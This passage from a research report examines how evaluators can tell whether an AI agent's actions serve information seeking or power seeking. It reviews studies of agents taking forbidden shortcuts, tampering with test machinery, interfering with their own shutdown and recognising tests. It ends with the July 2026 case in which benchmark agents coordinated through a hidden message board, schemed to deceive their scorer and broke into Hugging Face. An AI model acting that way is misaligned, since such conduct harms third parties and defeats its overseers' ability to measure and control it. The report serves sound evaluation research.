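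This calculation requires a known error rate, which an evaluator might estimate from repeated runs. It also treats errors as independent accidents. With a 5% error rate and a player whose intentions stay the same, a second defection would lower the observer's confidence to 12%. But an agent that falsely believes payroll matters to billing may open payroll files repeatedly. Because these mistakes all come from the same false belief, they are much weaker evidence of a bad motive than repeated accidents would be.

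### Ways to narrow the candidates

One remedy is to watch the agent in several environments and rule out any goal that doesn't explain its behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to identify the reward function, apart from its units, unless the agent has no preferences. They also give a method for choosing informative environments from a fixed list.

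The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, that its reward function is the same in all of them, and that the observer knows how each environment works. If the agent may be irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies, because observing it in more environments can't separate its goal from its planner. Amin and Singh's agent also sees its current state, so it has nothing to find out. Evaluators can still vary the environment, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover an agent exploring a server.

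An agent's uncertainty can help an observer infer its preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so an observer learns nothing about anyone's priorities from the decision. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people who care more about public health will decide differently from people who care more about freedom of movement.

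In the same way, an agent may have to decide whether to open a file that has probability q of being relevant to the fault. If it wants to keep its expected cost as low as possible, it opens the file whenever q is at least:

c = cost of opening a file needlessly ÷ (that cost + cost of missing a relevant file)

If missing a relevant file is 19 times as bad as opening one needlessly, a file is worth opening when its chance of being relevant is above 5%. Call this threshold c. An evaluator who sees the agent open files with an 8% chance of being relevant and leave those with a 3% chance can infer that the agent's c lies between 3% and 8%. If agents were always certain which files mattered, cautious and reckless ones would open the same files, and an evaluator couldn't estimate c from their choices.

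Laidlaw and Russell's results cover separate choices between two options, where the observer knows the probabilities, and extend to some kinds of imperfect decision-maker. But they assume that a right decision is always better than a wrong one. An agent that wants passwords would violate this assumption because it benefits from opening files the task doesn't need. It might open a password file even when q is close to zero. An evaluator could notice that no plausible c explains this, but would first have to rule out that the agent had overestimated q.

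The most direct response to that problem is to infer beliefs and goals together. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, do this for a puzzle in which a player has to find keys hidden in boxes, unlock doors and reach one of four gems. An observer knows neither which gem the player wants nor where the player expects the keys to be. Leaving aside uncertainty about the puzzle itself, the calculation is:

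P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(starting beliefs) × the product over all steps of P(action | current beliefs, goal)

The model assumes that the player usually picks actions with a low expected cost and updates its beliefs after seeing inside a box. If the player walks past two boxes to look in a third, the model infers that the player expected a key there. If that box is empty and the player then passes box 2 to reach box 1, the model infers that the player now thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold one. The model's inferences correlated highly with people's judgements of what the player believed.

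For the payroll example, a model like this would compare "wants a repair and thinks payroll matters" with "wants payroll access and knows payroll doesn't matter". Once the agent has evidence that billing doesn't use payroll, it should lose interest in payroll if it was mistaken, but it has no reason to if it wants access.

This approach requires a list of possible goals, a list of possible starting beliefs and a model of how each pairing of goal and belief leads to action. If the true goal isn't on the list, the probability will be divided among the wrong goals. *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the observer knows the agent's starting belief exactly, which removes the uncertainty about beliefs that makes the payroll case hard.

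Ying and colleagues also estimate the value of each action with a shortcut called QMDP, which averages the value over the situations the player thinks possible, as if the player would learn the truth right after acting. Under that assumption, the player never has a reason to act just to find something out. Delecki and colleagues, whose own planner avoids the shortcut, warn that it can do badly when information gathering matters. QMDP works for the puzzle because the player walks to a box both to look for a key and to get one. But the model couldn't explain why a player would climb a tower to see the whole maze, and reading a server's documentation is more like climbing the tower.

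### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

Evaluators can use the same reasoning without modelling the agent fully. As an invented example, suppose power seeking occurs in 2% of runs like the one on the billing server, so the odds are 2 to 98. For each new piece of evidence, the evaluator multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is under power seeking than under the innocent alternatives.

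The agent first lists directories and reads configuration files. If these actions are twice as likely under power seeking as under other motives, the odds of power seeking rise from 2:98 to 4:98, a probability of about 4%. The agent then repairs the service but keeps a working credential after the task ends. If that is 40 times as likely under power seeking, the odds rise to 160:98, a probability of about 62%, which leaves about a 38% chance that the agent had another motive.

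The result depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Before any evidence | After reconnaissance | After keeping the credential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 14% |
| 2% | 4% | 62% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |

An evaluator can easily count the same evidence twice. Doubling the odds of power seeking for each of ten directory listings would raise its probability from 2% to 95%, even though the agent had only listed directories. But an agent that has listed nine directories will probably list a tenth whatever its motive, so the tenth should hardly change the odds.

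The factor of 40 is also a strong claim. Even if every power-seeking agent keeps the credential, the factor can be that high only if no more than 2.5% of innocent agents keep it too. To establish that with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 119 innocent runs in which the agent never kept a credential. If the model copies passwords into its notes in 95 of 100 ordinary runs, the factor can't be much above 1.05, and the probability stays at about 4%.

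The behaviour of power-seeking agents is harder to measure, because evaluators don't have logs known to come from them. The SysAdmin runs in which the agent was told to acquire privileges are a substitute, but an agent told to seek power has less reason to hide it. Evaluators will often have to guess how power-seeking agents behave, and they should report how the result changes with the guess.

### Why late actions separate the motives better

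Early in a task, an agent whose only goal is to finish it has a lot to learn, so it has good reason to test the password on the billing server, just as an agent seeking access does.

The agent has fewer innocent reasons to keep the login as the task goes on. Once the service is running and the agent has checked it, nothing more that it learns can improve the repair, and the task no longer requires the login. The agent has also had time to test any mistaken beliefs against the evidence. But the login is still useful to an agent that wants continued access. Keeping it is therefore much less likely under the innocent motive than it was an hour earlier, and about as likely as before under power seeking, so the likelihood ratio shifts toward power seeking.

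Whether an action counts as late depends on what the agent believes. The models in SysAdmin knew which tasks were coming, so keeping a credential from the third task could be preparation for the fourth. An agent may also be unsure whether its repair worked. McGregor and colleagues consider an agent that tries to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once and may not find out when it has. In their framework, it should act as though it hasn't yet succeeded, because its further actions matter only in that case. Such an agent could go on searching a server long after the repair without valuing the access for its own sake.

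Evaluators should also distinguish keeping a credential from failing to delete it. An agent that leaves a password in its notes may just be untidy. Renewing a login that was about to expire, or moving the password to storage that outlasts the session, is a deliberate step, and only a step like that could justify a factor of 40.

A capable agent could also exploit the pattern by collecting everything it wants at the start, when exploration is easiest to excuse. Late actions are therefore most useful for inferring motive when the agent isn't trying to mislead the evaluator.

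### Uncertainty and empowerment in a video game

Psychologists have compared how well rival motives explain recorded behaviour. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to create new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Players get no reward beyond their discoveries.

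The researchers gave every possible combination two scores. One measured uncertainty and favoured elements the player had rarely used. With T for the number of attempts so far and t for the number that used a given element, each element contributed:

uncertainty = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

The other score was empowerment, which here means the number of further elements that the result of a combination could help create, rather than a channel capacity in bits. For example, combining life and clay makes a human, which can help create 83 other elements, while combining life and space makes an alien, which can help create one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers estimated them with neural networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game's rules.

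They then paired each of the 4.69 million combinations that players tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and measured how well the two scores predicted the choice. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty a weight of 0.22, so players seemed to care more about what an element would let them do next. To test whether players just preferred combinations that looked likely to work, the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, though its weight fell to 0.08.

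In a smaller experiment, 97 people played a simplified version of the game with ordinary names and pictures, and another 98 played by the same rules with nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second, while the weight on uncertainty was 0.09 in both. The second group presumably had the same motives as the first, but couldn't tell which elements would give them more options later. Likewise, an agent that shows no preference for credentials may not know where they are.

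In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave the same game to four language models from 2024, with 500 attempts per run. They ran most of the models five times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. People discovered 42 elements on average in 500 attempts.

| Model | Average elements discovered | Weight on empowerment |
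|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9 | Below people's |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25 | Below people's |
| GPT-4o | 35 | Below people's |
| o1 | 177 | Above people's |

Most of the models had empowerment weights near zero and relied mainly on uncertainty. The exception, o1, was trained to reason at length before answering. These models are now far behind the best, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents explore.

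The low weights probably reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of interest. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit hints about strategy, its discoveries didn't improve significantly. They also found that LLaMA 3.1 70B represented uncertainty most strongly in its 2nd layer and empowerment only in its 72nd, and suggest that the model chose too early to use empowerment. So if a new model seems more interested in power than an older one, an evaluator has to check whether it has merely become better at recognizing what is useful.

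Random behavior can look like curiosity in these fits. Raising the temperature increased the models' apparent reliance on uncertainty but had no significant effect on empowerment. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish uncertainty-guided exploration from random exploration. An agent choosing commands haphazardly on a server could therefore seem to be gathering information.

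Neither study compared information gathering with power seeking as this report defines it. Brändle and colleagues treat empowerment as a way of exploring, since players create useful elements in order to discover more. A player with a high weight on empowerment may be as purely curious as the agents that collected keys in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Recognising an attempt to learn by sight

People can sometimes tell what someone is trying to find out from movement alone. For *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Other people watched two silent videos of the same volunteer and judged which video showed which goal, so guessing would have been right half the time.

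| Experiment | Observers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coins for the number task, one large object for the shape task | 76.2% |
| Harder questions, which most volunteers got wrong | 65.9% |
| Identical contents in both tasks | 63.7% |
| Identical contents and minimal instructions to observers | 63.7% |

Observers did better than chance even with volunteers who got both questions wrong, so the movements revealed what people were trying to learn whether or not they succeeded. In a fifth experiment, the researchers asked observers why people were shaking the boxes, and 75% mentioned seeking information.

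These experiments compare two things a person might want to learn. A follow-up, *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024), comes closer to the evaluator's problem. The researchers made 216 videos of people either investigating a box's contents or trying to do something to them, such as shuffling them or making them jump. A hundred observers could tell the two apart, including those who were given no description of the particular actions.

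The ability to tell what someone is trying to learn by shaking a box probably depends on details that a log of commands lacks. Volunteers often shook the box up and down to judge how many objects it held, and tilted it from side to side to judge their shape. A command that reads a password file is the same text whatever the agent wants the password for. The order of commands and the agent's use of the results may still differ with its motive, but those are coarser clues. The volunteers also had no reason to disguise their aims.

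Even if an evaluator matched the observers' best accuracy on single runs, a verdict of power seeking would raise the probability that the agent is seeking power from a starting value of 2% to only about 6%.

### Estimating empowerment from agents' runs

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much influence language-model agents have over their surroundings, without specifying a goal. Unlike standard empowerment, which is a maximum over everything the agent could do, their measure covers how much information its actions carry about later states when it behaves as it normally does. The contribution of one action is the average, over later states, of:

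log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) ÷ P(later state | current state)]

An action scores highly if it makes some later states much more likely than they would otherwise be. On a website, two differently worded pages may represent the same state, so the method converts text into lists of numbers that capture its meaning. It then trains a neural network to estimate the probabilities. In simple puzzles where the researchers could calculate the right answers, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

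They then tested whether the method could detect an agent gaining access. They removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a valid username is useless without the password.

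The method therefore identified an important moment without prior information that logins matter. But the agent had to log in to do its assigned task, so the high score marked an ordinary step. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment "does not necessarily mean" that an agent is seeking power, and they suggest using the measure for preliminary screening.

High empowerment estimates sometimes came from confusion. When Qwen2.5-32B worked on a copy of Reddit, it left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit. This gave it a high estimate even though it did badly at the tasks. In a simulated retail service where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages.

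The formula also gives low scores to habitual behaviour. Suppose an agent in a given situation logs in with probability p, and nothing else it does leads to the states behind the login. Logging in then scores log₂(1 ÷ p). An agent that logs in half the time scores 1 bit, one that does so 95% of the time scores 0.07 bits, and one that always does so scores 0, because its action was never in doubt. Calculated exactly, the measure would give the lowest score to the agent most determined to get in. Standard empowerment doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what the agent could do as well as what it usually does.

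### Applying these methods to open-ended tasks

Little Alchemy suits this kind of analysis because the researchers could list every option and score it under each motive. On a server, the possible commands are almost unlimited, and their value depends on what the agent has already learned. An evaluator could ask a judge model to propose plausible alternatives at each step and estimate how useful each would have been for the task and for gaining access. The conclusion would then depend on the judge's estimates as well as the agent's behaviour.

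An agent's log also provides much less evidence than Brändle and colleagues had. They analyzed millions of choices, and their weights describe players in general. The average player tried 158 combinations, all the same kind of action, while an agent's log may contain only two or three actions that bear on its motive. An evaluator with hundreds of runs might learn how a model tends to behave, but that tendency provides only a starting probability for the motive in a particular run.

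Brändle and colleagues' comparison of equally successful combinations carries over better to an agent's log. An evaluator could look for moments when two actions would have served the task equally well but given the agent different amounts of access. Suppose the billing agent needs one database record and could get it through either a read-only account or an administrator account. Needing the record doesn't explain why it would choose the administrator account. If it does so repeatedly, while knowing that the read-only account would work, the evaluator has better evidence of power seeking than any amount of reconnaissance could provide. The agent may still be choosing out of habit, and many logs contain no such choice unless the evaluator builds one into the environment.

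## Changing the situation to see which motive the behaviour follows

An evaluator can build such a choice into the environment, then run the same agent again with one thing changed. Two motives that could each explain the original actions may lead to different actions in the new version. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, investigated why language models had cheated, deceived or blown the whistle, and found that changes of this kind were by far their most effective way to check a suspected motive. The change has to affect what the agent could learn or gain. SysAdmin's two-by-two design varied whether the agent faced a threat and whether it saw a notice of review, which put pressure on the agent but didn't change how useful information or access was for the task.

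### Information that can't affect the outcome

Psychologists test whether people want knowledge for its own sake by offering them information they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), 40 people played a lottery many times. Each round paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability, and participants knew that their choices couldn't change the result. Before learning it, they chose one of two sets of five cards to watch. The cards turned over one at a time, three seconds apart. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss, while the colours in the other set were unrelated to the result. Both sets looked alike and took equally long, so the only advantage of the informative set was learning the result earlier.

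The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if the participant won. Someone who cared only about money would have been indifferent when it was free and would never have paid for it. Participants chose it on 44% of trials. They clearly preferred it when it was free, and some still chose it at 5 cents. On average they gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. If the four prices came up equally often, always choosing the informative set would have cost about 11%, so participants wanted the information but often declined to pay for it.

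Starlings and pigeons also give up part of a reward for early information they can't use. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early.

These choices can't be power seeking in any ordinary sense, because knowing the result gives no influence over it. They may not be pure curiosity either. For 37 of the 40 participants, a model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted better than one in which they care only about money. When people can reveal only one of two lottery prizes, many prefer to reveal the one likely to be larger, even if revealing the other would remove more uncertainty, seemingly because they enjoy looking forward to good news.

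The information also has to be useless from the subject's point of view. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking* argues that people generally pursue useful information, even in situations where researchers had attributed their behaviour to curiosity. An evaluator could make the same mistake by attributing an agent's behaviour to curiosity when it reads an irrelevant file that it expects to help with its next task.

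### A causal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if some alternative action would become just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed under it too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

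Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π̂:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as π would have caused it

Y must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. This excludes side effects like Alice's car. The full definition fixes each outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's action made a difference.

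An evaluator rarely knows an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the evaluator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and never keeps its original policy when an alternative would be just as good, which rules out keeping a policy out of habit.

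Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that trained with the coin in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. They also tested the language model GPT-4. It told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help, but when the user added that an ambulance was coming, it gave advice about aspirin instead. This suggests that it intended to get the user medical help.

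The same test can be applied to line 2 of the billing log, where the agent read a configuration file that contained both settings and a password. To supply the information without the access, the evaluator could put the settings in the instructions and leave out the password. To supply the access without the information, the evaluator could give the agent an open database session but not the settings. Suppose that reading the file costs the agent 1 unit of effort, and that it reads the file whenever what it would still gain is worth more than that. All five of these agents would read the file in the original version:

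| Value of the settings and the access to the agent | Settings supplied | Access supplied | Both supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings 3, access 0 | Stops | Reads | Stops |
| Settings 0, access 3 | Reads | Stops | Stops |
| Settings 3, access 3 | Reads | Reads | Stops |
| Settings 0.6, access 0.6 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Neither, but it reads from habit | Reads | Reads | Reads |

An agent that values information and power at 3 each has two sufficient reasons to read the file, so it still reads the file when either one is removed. An evaluator who tried only one change at a time would mistake this for habit. An agent that values each at 0.6 needs both reasons, so it stops reading the file once it is given the settings. An evaluator who made only that change would mistake it for a pure information seeker. Evaluators need all of these versions of the situation to tell the five agents apart.

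Aditya and Gerson found a case where a model had several motives. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and left it a document revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the document cut this to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other concerns, such as legal risk and harm to investors.

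### Instrumental Choices

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the incentives of agents that worked through a command line. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The other shortcuts are:

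- using a more privileged account to submit a computing job
- overriding maintenance controls to finish a software release
- disabling cost controls that would end a training run
- interfering with the scheduled shutdown of the agent's own machine
- moving funds into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes
- leaving hidden notes for future sessions

The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the files and tools. This follows Gerson and Aditya's advice in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* to avoid nudging the model towards the behaviour under study.

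Each task comes in eight versions. Ten models attempted every version three times, for 168 samples per model and 1,680 in total. The published rates imply these counts:

| Version | Samples with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
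| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Official route blocked, shortcut forbidden | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut give the most informative comparison. The number of agents taking it fell from 17 to 1 when it no longer helped with the task. Agents that wanted extra credits or privileges for their own sake would still have had reason to take them. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, while telling agents that success was critical had no effect. The agents seem to have taken shortcuts mainly to finish their work.

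A program labelled each sample based on the environment's final state and flagged 84. The researchers added two Kimi K2.6 samples that the program had marked invalid because the model had tampered with the test's machinery, which brought the adjusted total to 86, or 5.1%. In one of the two, the model edited a file so that the official route no longer counted as blocked.

Three language models then reviewed the 86 samples and judged 83 of them to be shortcuts taken to complete the task. In two of the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and refused to interfere with the shutdown. The program had apparently misclassified a command that read a file as one that wrote to it, so it labelled information gathering as an attempt to gain control. The researchers reported these errors but left the total at 86.

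The rates differed greatly between models. The highest were 17.3% of samples for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which together accounted for two-thirds of all cases in which a model took the shortcut. The project's web page, also titled *Instrumental Choices*, gives rates of 6.5% for Kimi K2.6, 4.2% for MiniMax M2.7, 2.4% for GLM-5.1 and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had four cases between them, including the two that the program had mislabelled. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

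In a follow-up, the researchers tested the two Gemini models on three of the tasks with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead complete the task by filing a report about the obstacle, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. By Ward and colleagues' test, this suggests that they had taken the shortcut in order to complete the task. But a reminder to report obstacles rather than break the rules also cut the number to 4, without offering another way to complete the task. The option to file a report may therefore have reduced shortcuts by making the rule clearer.

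A much larger study found that usefulness mattered less. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 features independently. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose had only a small effect, while giving the model a goal, or a conflict between its goals and people's, had much larger ones. They take this as some evidence that prominent parts of the scenario influence models more than consequences do.

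They also caution that their signals of usefulness were often subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent working on the task could find out whether it needed the shortcut, which may explain the difference. Neither study separates information gathering from power seeking, because neither offers agents the information without the access.

### Four changes that separate the motives

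Four changes to the billing task would do more to separate the motives. The table distinguishes an agent that wants information for its task from one that is curious for its own sake, because the two can behave differently:

| Change | Wants information for the task | Curious | Wants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the answer early | Stops searching and makes the repair | Turns to things it still doesn't know | Keeps looking for passwords |
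| Make the information useless | Doesn't look | Looks, even at some cost | Looks only where it might find access |
| Offer access that teaches nothing | Declines, unless the repair needs it | Declines | Accepts |
| End the task while access remains | Lets the login expire | Keeps the login only while there is something new to read | Renews the login |

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tried the first change on language-model agents, though for a different purpose. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, they planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution file in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw a command documented as returning "the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of runs but used it in fewer than 7%.

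The agents didn't seem to suspect a trap. A judge model read the reasoning of two models in runs where they had seen the solution but not used it. It found no suspicion, and in most of these runs the reasoning never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution directly into the prompt, agents used it and succeeded much more often.

Habit is therefore a serious rival explanation. An agent that keeps opening files after the answer has appeared on its screen may be following a routine, so this behaviour is weak evidence about whether it wants passwords. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing the answer. Even so, an evaluator should put the answer in the instructions and check that the agent has registered it. An agent may also keep searching because it doubts the answer, as a careful engineer might, so the evaluator should give it a quick way to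 verify the answer.

There seems to be no published version of the second change for language-model agents. The closest real case is the attack on Hugging Face, where activity dropped when the attack yielded nothing useful, but that case was uncontrolled. An evaluator could adapt Bennett and colleagues' design by telling the billing agent to restart the service in an hour, whatever caused the fault. While it waited, the agent could give up some of its remaining turns to read a report on the cause. The report would contain no passwords and couldn't affect the restart, so its value of information for the task would be zero. An agent that kept giving up turns to read such reports would show something like curiosity.

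The permitted but useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices* comes close to the third change. A single case in 210 suggests that these models rarely take spare resources or privileges for their own sake, at least in short tasks. But the researchers made the shortcut useless only for the task, and did not check whether the agent could learn anything from it. A stricter test would offer an administrator login to a database that the agent had already read in full.

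Neither benchmark tests the fourth change. The task about hidden notes is similar, but its agent has work to hand over for the next day, so keeping notes could help with that work. A better test would tell the agent that the repair had passed its checks and that no more work would follow, then leave it with two logins about to expire, one for records it had never seen and one for a database it had already read in full. A curious agent would have reason to renew only the first, while one that wanted to keep its access might renew both.

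### Why the results can mislead

An agent that recognises a test may behave well in every version, whatever its motive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test and found 11 clear cases. In ten, the model didn't take the shortcut; in one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." In the eleventh, the same model suspected that it was in a safety exercise but took the shortcut anyway. The search could find only suspicions expressed in readable text, so the true number may be higher.

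If agents recognise every version as a test equally often, the difference in behaviour between versions shrinks but keeps the same direction. The greater danger is that the change itself reveals the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several features of the environment affected how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. Whether the misbehaviour would succeed had about as much effect as a threat to the model.

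Suppose an agent takes an administrator login in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs where the login is useful and 60% of runs where it is useless, the evaluator will see it take the login in 18% and 8% of those runs. The agent would seem to respond to the login's usefulness, although the difference comes entirely from its suspicion. The third change is especially vulnerable to this error, because a powerful login that serves no purpose looks like bait.

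An evaluator can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Aditya and Gerson did this with Kimi K2.5 and found nearly identical behaviour in both. They distinguish a model that detects only that its surroundings are artificial from one that works out what the test measures, since only the second can choose the behaviour that would make it look good. The comparison misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

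Changing the situation can also change how the agent sees its task. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A naive use of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how. More plausibly, GPT-4 recognised from the added sentence what the text was about, or gave more weight to avoiding harm because of it. Similarly, the billing agent might avoid the configuration file because being told that it already has database access reminds it that passwords are sensitive. The evaluator could check for this by mentioning the access in another version without granting it.

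Some tasks are too easy to reveal either motive. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, nearly always by that route. They seldom needed the shortcut, and the shortcut rate was only 1.9%. An evaluator would need about 2,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved this rate. When the official route was blocked, the shortcut rate was 17.6%, and about 230 runs of each version would be enough.

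Making a task harder until the behaviour appears also biases the comparison. Suppose an evaluator keeps adjusting the version with a useful login until the agent often takes the login, then makes the login useless and reruns the task. The agent will probably take it less often even if usefulness doesn't matter, because the evaluator stopped at a version whose high rate was partly due to chance or a quirk of that exact setup. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their environments because misbehaviour was rare at first. To limit this bias, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, rather than only on the version they expected to produce the most misbehaviour.

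## Checking the agent's stated reasons: the Hugging Face case

Evaluators can't always rerun an agent in a changed situation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and barred even its own researchers from using it. Investigators had to infer the agents' motives from records of their actions, which included their chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts.

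Judged by their actions alone, the agents were acquiring credentials and access, but the aim they mostly stated in their reasoning was to learn how OpenAI scored their evaluation so that they could fool the scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached this conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, and the messages the agents had sent each other. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report.

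### How the attack came about

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

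On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

The agents didn't simply submit the flag. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and the paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would notice and fail it. Much of the work on the board therefore went into deceiving this scorer. Agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of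 their actions and interfere with the scoring.

The attack grew out of this work. Agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of records from other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The next day, agents used flaws in the site to read private data and then run their own commands on its servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. About 700 took part in total. Roughly 95% of them ran on the internal research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

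### What the actions alone suggested

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. An evaluator with only this list and the ExploitGym instructions would have called the access power seeking under almost any rule, because the task required none of it.

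The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. An intruder who wanted influence over Hugging Face's users would have had little reason to be so selective.

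The agents were less selective with the company's own systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the agents obtained production credentials, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers. Hugging Face also didn't infer the motive from actions alone, because by then it knew that the agents had been taking a test.

The investigators emphasised different motives:

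| Investigator | Main evidence | Motive emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier | Recovered actions and the platform's own logs | Stealing the test's solutions |
| OpenAI | Reasoning, actions and final outputs | Finding solutions online, and satisfying the scorer the agents expected |
| Wijk and colleagues | Reasoning, actions and the message board | Learning how the scorer worked |

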